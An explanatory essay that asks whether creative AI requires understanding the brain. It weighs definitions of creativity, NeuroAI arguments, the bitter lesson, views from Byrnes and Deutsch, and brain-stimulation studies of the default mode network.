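# Does creative AI require understanding the brain? Brain-first, engineering and hybrid routes compared

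## What creativity means here, and three routes to automating it

Computational creativity is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research on programs that come up with new things, such as pictures, melodies, jokes, molecules and proofs. According to *Computer Models of Creativity*, by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims. Many people consider that summer school the start of AI. But Ada Lovelace had already denied, in 1843, that the mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage could originate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) treats her remark as the classic statement of scepticism about creative computers.

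Nobody can fully explain how human brains produce new ideas. Some researchers conclude that we need this explanation before we can build creative machines. Others expect mathematics, data and computing power to be enough, either alone or with a few ideas from brain science. Settling this disagreement requires facts about particular machines and some agreement on what would count as success, but people who argue about creative machines often mean different things by "creative".

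### New and valuable

Most psychologists define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, and "creativity" below means producing such things. Novelty alone is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be new. A valuable product may be useful, beautiful, correct or just interesting. It need not be morally good, since embezzlers can be creative too. The philosopher Berys Gaut addresses this by requiring that the product be good of its kind.

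Value is easier to define in some fields than in others. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), a National Humanities Center essay for general readers, Boden notes that scientists can often state their criteria clearly enough for a program to apply them, while aesthetic values are hard even to put into words. So the clearest cases of machine creativity should come from games, mathematics and code, where a program can check its own results.

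Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who had it, and historically creative if nobody had it before. Newton's calculus was a creative achievement even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton did not copy it. Psychological novelty is what matters to Boden, because she wants to explain how minds work.

The priority is reversed for machines because it is harder to find out what they have already seen. When a schoolchild reinvents a theorem, a teacher can usually find out whether the child had seen it before. A language model may have trained on most of the web, so it can be nearly impossible to tell whether it had seen a particular result. A result that no human had before avoids this problem, because anything new to history is also new to the system that produced it.

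### Boden's three kinds

Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. One of her examples is the model of the atom as a small solar system.

Exploratory creativity works within what she calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking and its rules (chess, the sonnet, classical physics), and finds possibilities the rules already allowed. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their group developed the BACON programs from the mid-1970s. The programs recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from measurements scientists had made centuries earlier. The programmers had programmed BACON to search for mathematical relationships, trying the simplest first.

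Transformational creativity changes the rules. Under the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, which opened up aromatic chemistry. Boden contrasts this with BACON. She argues that the great step in early physics was to ask whether mathematics describes the world at all, and BACON's programmers had already taken that step for it.

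The distinction between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Even a small rule change permits something that was impossible before, and some theorists argue that changing the rules is only exploring the larger space of possible rules. Boden replies that exploring leaves every starting rule in place and transforming does not. That is true, but someone still has to judge whether a given change was deep or cosmetic. Anyone who claims that a machine has or hasn't achieved transformational creativity should therefore specify which rule changed.

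### How current systems produce things

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts those weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In reinforcement learning, the system has no example answer to copy. Instead, it tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring choices more likely.

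A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. As Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) explain in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A program writes by sampling, which means picking a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. After the first round of training, developers commonly add a shorter round of reinforcement learning, with scores based on human ratings or on a check of whether the answer was right.

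The temperature setting controls how varied the sampling is. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the model gives two candidate tokens 80% and 20%, a temperature of 2 moves them to about 67% and 33%, and a temperature of 0.5 moves them to about 94% and 6%. Raising the temperature increases variety but not value, because most unlikely tokens fit the context poorly.

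In 2009 Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for machines, because no program had anything like an adult's store of associations. Training on most of the web has largely solved that problem. Franceschelli and Musolesi, who judge creativity fairly strictly, credit LLM-based systems with both combinational and exploratory creativity. They mention a new formula in theoretical physics that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found by spotting a pattern in expressions it had simplified.

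They argue that a program that samples from a model of human language cannot achieve transformation, because it stays within what humans have already thought. This argument has a gap, which they partly concede, because further training can push a model away from the human patterns it first learned. After enough training to maximize a score, it is no longer just a model of what people write. They also published in April 2026, before that year's larger AI results in mathematics.

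### Judging the product or the process

Suppose a program produces a melody that musicians find new and good. Whether that is enough to make the melody creative is a long-running dispute, and *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) describes the two sides. On the product-first view, held by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, something is creative if it is novel and appropriate, and judges need not know where it came from. On the process-first view, it must also come about in the right way, which for many who hold this view involves a conscious intention.

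Gaut argues that creativity requires intention. If you knocked over a set of paints in a studio and by luck they made a beautiful and original painting on a canvas, hardly anyone would call you creative. Other philosophers add that "creative" is a word of praise, and that people do not earn praise for accidents.

Machines then don't count as creative, however good their output is. In *Review of: "The Hard Problems of AI"*, the psychologist Mark Runco (2025), who co-wrote a much-cited paper on the standard definition of creativity, calls their work "artificial creativity" because they have no self to express and take up problems only when prompted. He argues that if AI can satisfy the standard definition, the definition was too loose. He compares AI to a submarine, which moves through water without swimming.

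The paint example is a good one, but it proves less than Gaut wants. It rules out luck, and intention is only one way of ruling out luck. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan offers a guitar tuned to an open chord: strum it and the notes harmonise, which is no accident, though nobody intended that particular sound. Training tunes a network in much the same way. Pearson and colleagues build on this and treat creativity as an ability, something an agent could exercise repeatedly without relying on chance. A stated intention is good evidence of the ability. So is a run of successes. The spill fails because it won't happen twice. (They also count how often the phrase "creative AI" turns up in books and news, as a sign that ordinary usage has moved. This is weaker, since, as they admit, the phrase turns up in denials too.)

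Self-evaluation is a process criterion that an outsider can check. Many creative systems have a generator, which proposes candidates, and a critic, which scores or rejects them. Boden thought the critic was harder to build. In 1991 Karl Sims published a graphics program that mutated its own image-making code and produced pictures quite unlike their predecessors, but a person, either Sims or a visitor, had to act as the critic and choose which pictures would breed. An LLM agent, meaning an LLM that runs in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter, can test and discard its own output. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that this comes close to the cycle of generating and evaluating that Amabile described in people, though they still find no intrinsic motivation or intention in it.

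*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) treats product, process and agent as separate grounds for calling a machine creative. This helps separate the question of whether a system has a working critic, which concerns its process, from the much harder question of whether it has conscious intentions, which concerns the agent.

The criterion for creativity determines what counts as evidence about whether creative AI requires understanding the brain. If creativity requires human inner experience by definition, no engineering success could count against the brain-first route. If only the product matters, a lucky accident counts as much as a method. The workable approach is to judge from the product whether something creative happened, then examine the process by asking how many attempts it took, who picked the winner, and whether the system could do it again.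 Runco is right that a description of a submarine would not teach anyone to swim, which should concern teachers but not engineers who only want a machine that produces creative work.

### The routes and the claims behind them

The brain-first route means building creative machines only after working out how the brain produces new ideas. The engineering route uses mathematics, data, computing power, and trial and error, with no theory of the brain. The hybrid route is engineering that takes particular ideas from brain science and keeps the ones that work. Boden saw the engineering attitude in computer artists. Most of their programs don't closely match how the mind works and only have to produce good results. By contrast, the composer Palle Dahlstedt, quoted in Science News' *Artificial intelligence challenges what it means to be creative*, wants AI to model the causes of music.

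The brain-first route depends on experiments with people, often using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen while someone lies in a scanner. Active brain regions receive more oxygenated blood, so the images show roughly where activity rose, with a lag of a few seconds. The science writer RJ Mackenzie (2025) reports in *Can AI Truly Match Human Creativity?* that brain imaging led researchers to link creative thinking with one network active in daydreaming and another active in deliberate control.

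The Alternate Uses Task (AUT) asks people for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a brick. Scorers count the ideas (fluency) and rate how rare they are (originality). The test is quick and cheap, unlike brain scanning. But it measures novelty far better than value, and spending a few minutes in a scanner thinking of uses for a brick is very different from discovering the ring structure of benzene.

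People who argue about the routes tend not to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that understanding the brain is necessary for building creative machines, that it is useful, and that it makes no difference.

The claim that creative AI requires understanding the brain is the boldest and the easiest to refute. One creative system whose builders had no theory of how the brain comes up with ideas would refute it, and since nobody yet has a complete theory of that kind, any machine that qualifies as creative today is a counterexample. Boden had a candidate in 2009, a program from the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip earned a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person. A defender of the claim can answer that a chip design is exploratory at best, and that the brain matters for transformational creativity. That position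 is legitimate if the defender says what would count as transformational before a machine achieves it. Engineering failures prove little in the meantime, because engineers may just need more time.

Neural networks complicate this a little, because their units began as simplified nerve cells. But a rough idea of how neurons pass signals is far from a theory of how people think of new things, so a creative neural network is still evidence that creative AI doesn't require understanding the brain. It is also evidence that some knowledge of the brain is useful.

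Usefulness is harder to show. The best tool is ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system and measuring what changes. For example, if a design has a module modelled on human memory, engineers can swap in a plain module of the same size, train both versions on the same data and compare them. This can show that the part helps, but not that anyone needed to study the brain to think of it. The alternative is historical evidence, such as documents showing that the designers took an idea from brain science and built it in. Those documents can't show whether the idea improves the finished system.

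An idea borrowed from biology also may not have come from the study of the brain. Genetic algorithms, which mutate designs and select the best, are based on evolution rather than neuroscience. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that used one to evolve oscillators in real electronic hardware. The team ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up the signal from a nearby PC monitor, and its behaviour depended partly on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in.

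The claim that brain science makes no difference is the hardest to establish because it is a negative. A clean ablation showing that a system depends on a part with a documented origin in neuroscience refutes the claim for that system. Supporting the claim requires showing that many brain-inspired parts can be replaced. The answer may also differ between systems, since an idea from neuroscience might save one team years of trial and error but contribute nothing to another team's design.

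## The arguments for and against starting from the brain

Most people who want to start from the brain say that studying it is the approach most likely to work, and few say that nothing else could. That is a claim about usefulness, so one creative machine built some other way doesn't refute it. Critics have to show that brain science has contributed less than its supporters think, or that something else works better.

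### The only working example

The simplest argument goes like this:

1. Human brains come up with new and valuable ideas in every field people have tried, and we know of nothing else that does.
2. Engineers who have one working example of something should find out how it works before designing their own.
3. So people who want to build a creative machine should start by studying the brain.

Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, call the human brain "the only existing proof" that this kind of intelligence is possible. (Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which used some ideas from neuroscience in its systems.) They also say that if neuroscientists found a new kind of computation that some mental ability depended on, engineers should consider building it in. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing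 Test*, are more guarded. They think the brain is the only example of intelligence everyone agrees on, though it may not be the upper limit.

The existence of the brain proves that creativity is physically possible, but there may be other ways to achieve it, and a single example is a poor guide to which of its features matter. Brains have neurons, a blood supply and a folded surface, and they need sleep and develop through childhood. Any of these features could be essential to creativity or an accident of evolution, and it is hard to tell which without a second creative system that lacks some of them. Engineers might build such a system before anyone knows which features of the brain are essential.

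Feather and colleagues want models of the brain to match its measured activity about as closely as one person's brain matches another's. This is a sensible test for such models, but it would be an odd way to judge a creative machine, since a machine could fail it completely and still write good music.

### What neuroscience has given AI so far

NeuroAI is research that combines neuroscience and AI. The best-known case for funding it comes from Zador, Escola, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They argue that basic research on brains would speed AI up, because neuroscience has long driven progress in AI and AI still lacks abilities that all animals share. They also propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must cope with the physical world as skilfully as the real one.

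In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Anthony Zador restates the case for starting from the brain with examples. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while the processors that run AI need thousands. Even very simple animals find food and get around for years without supervision.

This is a good argument about robotics and energy use, but it has less to do with creativity. The embodied Turing test was designed to shift attention from language and games to skills that evolution has been refining for 500 million years. A robot could pass for a mouse without ever having a creative idea. Human invention probably grew out of older abilities such as exploring and planning, as Zador and colleagues could reply. But AI systems learned to write proofs before they could forage like a mouse, so machines evidently don't have to acquire these abilities in the order evolution did.

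In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman (2024) checks the historical claim that neuroscience has driven AI, looking closely at two of the standard examples, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. He concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that most of the ideas went from AI to neuroscience.

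Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for years, go back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from single cells in the visual cortex. Each cell responded to light in one small part of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based a network design on these findings in 1980, and Yann LeCun's group trained the first practical version in 1989, to read handwritten digits. In these networks, all the detectors of one type in a layer use the same weights, each on a different patch of the image. For a 100-by-100-pixel image examined in 5-by-5 patches, one type of detector needs 25 weights, rather than the roughly 250,000 it would need if every position had its own.

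Hubel and Wiesel found that the regions their cells responded to differed in shape and layout, and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. This contradicted the assumption that made the networks practical to train, which was that these regions are shifted copies of one another.

Reinforcement learning has a similar history. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn and also to build machines that learn. Their central method, temporal difference learning, adjusts a prediction before the final result is in. In its basic form, the error it corrects is

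error = reward now + γ × (new prediction of future reward) − (old prediction of future reward)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A chess program that gave itself a 50% chance of winning, and one move later gives itself 70%, can raise the earlier estimate without waiting for the game to end.

Sutton and Barto published work on animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, using largely the same experimental results, but only the 1990 work contains the new method. Gershman reasons that if the animal data had been a strong source of ideas, the method would have appeared in 1981. Between the two publications, they had worked out the engineering problem more clearly. The famous findings on dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, came after 1990.

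Gershman argues that researchers can't discover the brain's principles just by looking at it. They need some idea of what to look for, and they have usually got it from other fields. For instance, theories of how the senses encode information drew on communications engineering, and models of memory drew on the physics of large numbers of particles.

Keith Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, builds on Gershman with the case of the Kalman filter, a method for tracking something from noisy measurements. In its simplest form it is one line:

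new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is larger when the measurement is more trustworthy. If the program predicts that a spacecraft is 100 km from some point, the sensor reads 110 km, and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 105 km. The program then predicts the next position from that estimate and repeats, so it doesn't need to store old measurements.

The electrical engineer Rudolf Kálmán published the Kalman filter in 1960. That autumn he presented it to a NASA team working on navigation around the Moon, who hadn't known about his work. By early 1961 the team was running an extended version in simulations. In 1995, cognitive scientists at MIT found that the filter predicted how people judge the position of their limbs in the dark. In 2007, neuroscientists proposed a brain circuit that could compute it. Murray admits that nobody has conclusive evidence that the brain does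 this.

Neuroscience did contribute to AI. Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, and taking an idea from the brain and then dropping the parts that get in the way is the hybrid route. He also passes quickly over the artificial neuron, which is probably the most important idea AI has taken from brain science. The claim "mostly in the other direction" is about quantity, but he supports it with well-chosen examples and no count. The history still counts against the brain-first route, because engineers didn't wait for a theory of the brain in any of these cases.

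### How unlike brains today's models are

Gershman's main cases date from the 1980s. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano makes a more up-to-date argument in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter. He grants that AI took several ideas from neuroscience, starting with the storage of information in the strengths of connections. But the recent leap in AI came from the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, which dates from 2017 and works very differently from a brain. So AI can advance by moving away from the brain, and Buonomano expects it to keep doing so.

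Before transformers, researchers had high hopes for recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry an internal state forward, somewhat as a brain does. These were hard to train on long texts because the error signal has to travel back through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.003% of the signal is left after 100 steps. If it is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold. A transformer avoids this by taking in the whole text at once, with each word tagged by position.

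A transformer compares every word with every other using a step called attention, which has little to do with attention in people. Most operations in a neural network multiply activity by stored weights, which real neurons could plausibly do. Attention multiplies two sets of activity by each other, which Buonomano considers awkward for neurons at best. Transformers also have no sense of time. ChatGPT, for example, can't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a program to do the waiting.

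This is strong evidence that a system can be very capable without working like a brain. But it only covers the things transformers do well, and a supporter of the brain can point to what they do badly, such as using energy efficiently. (Buonomano notes that engineers are going back to recurrent designs partly for that reason, though the new versions aren't very brain-like either.)

How much transformers differ from brains also depends on what you compare. Murray cites a 2021 study in which transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variation in recordings of people's brain activity during language tasks, far better than other language models did. Gershman calls this kind of match convergence. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, that is a fairly good clue that the method is on the right track. He thinks providing such evidence is a more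 realistic role for neuroscience than supplying the ideas. The evidence can help engineers choose between methods they already have, but it comes too late to be a reason for starting with the brain.

### The bitter lesson

The same Richard Sutton who studied animal learning wrote the most influential argument for relying on computing power. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws on 70 years of AI research:

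1. Researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs.
2. This helps at first, then stops helping, and can even get in the way.
3. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and the methods that make the most of it are search and learning.
4. So in the long run, general methods of search and learning win.

Sutton gives several examples. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

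Sutton mostly objects to building in the way researchers think they think, which comes from introspection and expertise rather than neuroscience, so most of his argument doesn't count against brain-first research. He wants programmers to build in "meta-methods" that can discover things for themselves. A learning rule copied from the brain would qualify, but a hand-built module for making analogies, based on a psychologist's theory of creativity, probably wouldn't. Sutton also allows that modern vision networks keep convolution, so at least one idea borrowed from the brain has survived the growth in computing power.

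Each of his examples also has a way to score results. Chess and Go have a winner, and developers can check a speech recognizer's output against a transcript. Search and learning need such a score, but nobody has a comparable one for whether a poem is good, and more computing power doesn't supply one by itself. Studying how people judge poems might help, or the judgements might simply become more training data, as ratings of LLM answers already have.

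### Byrnes on what language models can't learn

If there is room for a learning method from the brain, do we need one? Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks we will. He both expects and fears AI that learns the way people do. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) and the discussion below it, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Real invention means building new concepts on top of other new concepts, often for years.
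2. People can do this because learning changes their brains, so last month's difficult idea becomes this month's starting point.
3. An LLM's weights stay fixed while people use it, and notes in its context window (the text it can currently read) don't make up for that.
4. So LLMs will stay worse at real invention than a system that learns as a brain does.

Byrnes imagines training an LLM on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He is confident that it couldn't build on those ideas and make further progress. A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones below it. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a whole subject contains more of these steps than the model has layers. The model can write notes, but it has to read them with the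 same unchanged weights, so Byrnes thinks the notes only make the textbook longer. A student who knew no linear algebra would be just as baffled by the book on the first day, but could make sense of it after a few weeks of study.

One commenter gives a good answer. When a model writes down a clear explanation, its early layers can use it on the next pass and build on it, so writing gets around the limit on steps. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write the explanations it can use most easily. Byrnes replies that the textbooks already contain good explanations. As he says, nobody has run the experiment, so the two still disagree about what would happen.

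Byrnes also wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that about six months later, 10,000 AI agents found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Solving a famous problem isn't the same as inventing a framework like linear algebra, but the result still weakens Byrnes's argument.

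Another way around fixed weights is to retrain the model. A commenter on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) suggests letting a million copies of a model gather a week's experience each, then training the next model on the results. Byrnes expects models trained this way to absorb their own mistakes and get worse over time. That risk is serious for philosophy essays but smaller for mathematics and code, where a program can remove many of the mistakes before training starts.

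Even if Byrnes is right about LLMs, it doesn't follow that anyone needs neuroscience. Engineers built two of his own examples of real continual learning, DeepMind's Atari-playing network from 2013 and its game-playing program AlphaZero from 2017. In the interview he says that somebody might "reverse engineer or reinvent" the brain's way of learning, and reinventing it would be the engineering route. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), expects a new kind of AI to use neural networks and probably deep learning, which would make it fairly closely related to LLMs.

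### Deutsch's demand for a philosophical theory

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, also thinks AI is missing something fundamental, but he doesn't think neuroscientists will find it. In *Creative Blocks* (Deutsch, 2012), he argues that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says that people do this by conjecture and criticism (guessing and then weeding out the errors), not by extracting theories from observations. He argues that nobody can program this ability without understanding it, and that we don't yet understand it. He concludes that building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, is "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology".

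Like supporters of the brain-first route, Deutsch wants understanding to come before building, but he wants a different kind of understanding. His theory would apply to any creative thing, whatever it was made of. In a later essay, Deutsch (2019) says that all thinking entities, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. If that is true, creative AI could be built without brain scans.

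A theory doesn't have to come first, because evolution produced creative people by variation and selection, without a theory. Training a network can also produce abilities that nobody knows how to write down. For example, LLM developers never had to give their models a complete grammar of English.

Deutsch argues that the missing idea must be fairly compact, and that a single idea might be all we lack. He reasons that humans are creative and apes aren't, so the information for creativity must lie in the relatively small genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. But a small genetic change can have a large effect by acting on machinery that was already there. Similarly, adding one line to a long program can transform what it does, but you couldn't understand the new behaviour from that line alone.

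Conjecture and criticism also resembles a generator paired with a critic, which engineers have been building for decades. Deutsch would say that a critic with a fixed scoring rule isn't enough, because creative people can also reject the rule. He thinks that programmers who make a system incapable of breaking its constraints remove the creativity they were trying to build. This argument is the best part of his case, and it is close to Boden's idea of transformational creativity. Engineers can at least look for this kind of creativity by checking whether a system ever revises its own criteria and gets better results.

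Deutsch's more recent view is harder to test. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he now says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that you can't test for AGI the way you test software. On that view, no list of discoveries would be enough on its own to show that a machine has general intelligence. Choosing motivations may be a reasonable thing to require of a person, but that requirement doesn't tell us whether a machine can produce new and valuable ideas.

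### Birds and aeroplanes

People who favour the engineering route often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. By analogy, engineers could perhaps build creative AI without copying the brain.

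People usually reply, correctly, that the Wright brothers studied birds. Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute in May 1900 that buzzards seemed to right themselves by twisting the tips of their wings when a gust tipped them over. The brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings too.

Orville remembered it differently. In a 1941 letter he said they had watched birds closely, but he couldn't think of anything they had first learned that way. He compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, because you see how it works once you know what to look for. Gershman makes a very similar point about looking at brains. The brothers may both have been right, since Wilbur could have had the idea of twisting the wings before he noticed buzzards doing it. The brothers chose their wing shapes by testing a couple of hundred small models in a wind tunnel, and later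 designers replaced wing-twisting with hinged flaps. If birds did contribute something, it was useful until engineers found a better way to do the same job. That fits the hybrid route better than the brain-first or engineering route.

The analogy is also weaker because people disagree about whether a machine has been creative, while everyone can see whether an aeroplane has left the ground. Engineers also had some aerodynamics to work with, and there is no comparable science of creativity, but this difference matters less than it seems because the theory was far from complete when the Wrights flew in 1903. Ludwig Prandtl published the modern theory of how wings produce lift about 15 years later.

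### Copying a brain without understanding it

Another way to start from the brain is brain emulation, which means mapping a particular brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Researchers would slice and scan the brain, trace every neuron and connection, work out how each type of cell responds to its inputs, and simulate all of it. They would need to understand the parts, but not how the parts work together to produce a new idea.

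Deutsch argues in his essay that creative AI is possible in principle. He takes the known laws of physics to imply the universality of computation, meaning that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process as finely as you like. The brain is a physical process, so if brains are creative, some program could be too.

Whole-brain mapping and simulation have got about as far as the fruit fly. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Another team used that map to build a simulation with very simplified neurons, which correctly predicted some of the cells involved in tasting and feeding. In 2025 researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Scale is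 one difficulty, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Another is that a wiring diagram doesn't show how connections change as an animal learns, and a copy that couldn't learn would probably not have new ideas for long.

Buonomano's essay gives a reason to doubt that a full map of the brain would explain creativity. ChatGPT's developers already have a complete map of its connections and weights, but this hasn't given them a quick or deep understanding of how it works. Similarly, a perfect emulation of a composer might write good music and leave us no closer to understanding how the composer does it.

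Copying a composer's brain without understanding it would be fine for someone who only wanted the music. It would also help scientists, who could pause the copy, change one part and run it again, which they can't do with a living composer. The understanding would then come after the creative machine, the reverse of what the brain-first route proposes.

### What AI researchers expect

There is little survey evidence on how many researchers favour each route. The most relevant survey is in a report on the future of AI research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

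The survey question was about scaling, so the answers don't necessarily support going back to the brain, though people sometimes read them that way. Someone who doubts that scaling is enough may want better mathematics, more logic or a new kind of training, and have no interest in neuroscience. The question was also about AGI, which is a much higher bar than creativity. The respondents answered before the AI mathematics of 2026, so some may have changed their minds.

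## What brain experiments have shown about creative thinking

The brain-first route can work only if experiments show how people come up with new ideas in enough detail for engineers to base a design on it. Much of the recent research focuses on two brain networks.

### Free association and control

A brain network, in this sense, is a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together. Researchers find one by scanning people with fMRI, often at rest, and calculating how closely the signal from each region correlates with the signals from the others. They call this correlation functional connectivity. Regions in the same network can be far apart. A correlation between two regions doesn't show that either affects the other.

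The default mode network (DMN) is active when people daydream, remember or imagine things, and it usually becomes less active when they concentrate on the outside world. Its main hubs lie along the brain's midline, at the front and towards the back. The executive control network (ECN) is active in deliberate, goal-directed thought, and its hubs lie towards the outer sides of the frontal and parietal lobes. *The impact of transcranial random noise stimulation (tRNS) on alpha coherence* describes a third network, the salience network, as switching between the other two.

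The leading hypothesis is that the DMN supplies memories and loose associations, while the ECN steers the search and rejects bad ideas. Someone looking for unusual uses of a brick might drift from bricks to heaviness to boats, then consider whether a brick would make a usable anchor. In *Default and Executive Network Coupling Supports Creative Idea Production*, Beaty, Benedek and colleagues (2015) found that hubs of the two networks became more closely coupled while people did this kind of task, which they took as a sign of control over spontaneous thought.

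People could combine the two kinds of thinking by producing a batch of ideas and then judging them, or by judging each idea while it is still forming. An engineer would build a separate critic in the first case and a critic that guides every step of the generator in the second. *The time course of creativity* (Lloyd-Cox, Chen and Beaty, 2022) tracked both networks over time in 168 people and still treated it as an open question whether the two processes alternate or happen at the same time. *Neural dynamics during the generation and evaluation of creative and non-creative ideas* (November 2025) described how people recruit these networks in the two stages as "far from understood".

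The basic finding has held up reasonably well. In a study covered in PsyPost's *New study confirms some of the neurophysiological predictors of creativity* (2019), Jordan Poppenk and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, then gave 66 people three creativity tests, an intelligence test and a brain scan. They replicated many previously reported effects, including cooperation between the DMN and executive regions, but not all of them.

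### Stimulating the brains of awake patients

None of this shows that people need the DMN to be creative. To find out, researchers have to interfere with it and see what changes, which brain surgery occasionally lets them do. When surgeons remove a tumour near the language areas, they often keep the patient awake so they can apply a small current to the exposed brain and check whether speech falters. The current briefly disrupts a patch a few millimetres across.

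Shofty, Gonen and colleagues (2022), in *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking*, added the Alternate Uses Task (AUT) to operations like these. Of 22 eligible patients, they excluded six because of seizures during surgery and three because the current impaired their speech. Before each operation, the researchers mapped the patient's DMN with a six-minute scan. Nine of the remaining 13 patients had a DMN site the surgeon could reach. The other four served as controls and received the current outside the network.

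Without stimulation, each patient first thought of uses for a shoe, a button, a bedsheet, a nail and a paper clip. They then had up to a minute per object to do the same for a box, a car tyre, a cup, a pencil and a can, while the current went on and off every ten seconds. The scorer didn't know where the current had gone. Fluency was the average number of valid uses per object. For originality, the scorer looked up how many of 92 healthy adults had given the same answer. Using a shoe as a doorstop scored 0 because 14% of them had thought of it, and putting it on your head for balance training scored 2 because only about 1% had.

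Fluency fell during stimulation (F(1,11) = 7.47, P = 0.019), but originality didn't. F compares the size of the change with the unexplained variation between patients, and P is the probability of a result at least this large if nothing had changed. Fluency fell about as much in the control patients as in the DMN patients (P = 0.72 for a difference between the groups), so the planned comparison gave no evidence that the effect was specific to the DMN.

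The current may not have caused the drop. Every patient thought of uses for one fixed list of objects without stimulation, then for a second fixed list with it. If it is harder to think of uses for a can than for a bedsheet, or if people tire during brain surgery, fluency would fall anyway. A control group normally deals with this problem, but here the control group got worse too.

The case for the DMN therefore rests on an analysis the researchers did afterwards. The brain can shift once the surgeon has opened the skull, so the current may have missed its target. They took the spot where the current had actually gone, mapped the regions connected to it in that patient's scan, and measured how much this map overlapped with a standard map of the DMN:

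overlap = 2 × (area in both maps) ÷ (area of the first map + area of the second map)

Two maps of 100 points each that share 40 points would score 0.4, and identical maps would score 1. Only patients who scored 0.4 or more had a clear drop in fluency. The difference was large (F = 12.62, P = 0.005). The affected sites were in several lobes, as you would expect if the network matters more than the location.

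This is a sensible way to correct for a moving brain, but the result is much weaker evidence than the P value suggests. Researchers can divide 13 people into two groups in many ways, and the P value is calculated as if they had considered only one. Someone needs to repeat the experiment with the cut-off fixed in advance.

Two years later, Bartoli, Devara and colleagues (2024), a team that included Shofty, reported the opposite pattern in *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking*. They studied 13 epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Nine received stimulation at a DMN site during the second of three blocks of tasks. Originality fell, but fluency, scored with less weight on near-identical answers, did not. Mind wandering didn't change measurably.

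The drop was small. The researchers scored originality with software that estimates how far the meaning of an answer is from the meaning of the object, on a scale from 0 to 2. The median went from 0.97 to 0.94. (Distance in meaning is a rough stand-in for originality, and it says nothing about whether the idea would work.)

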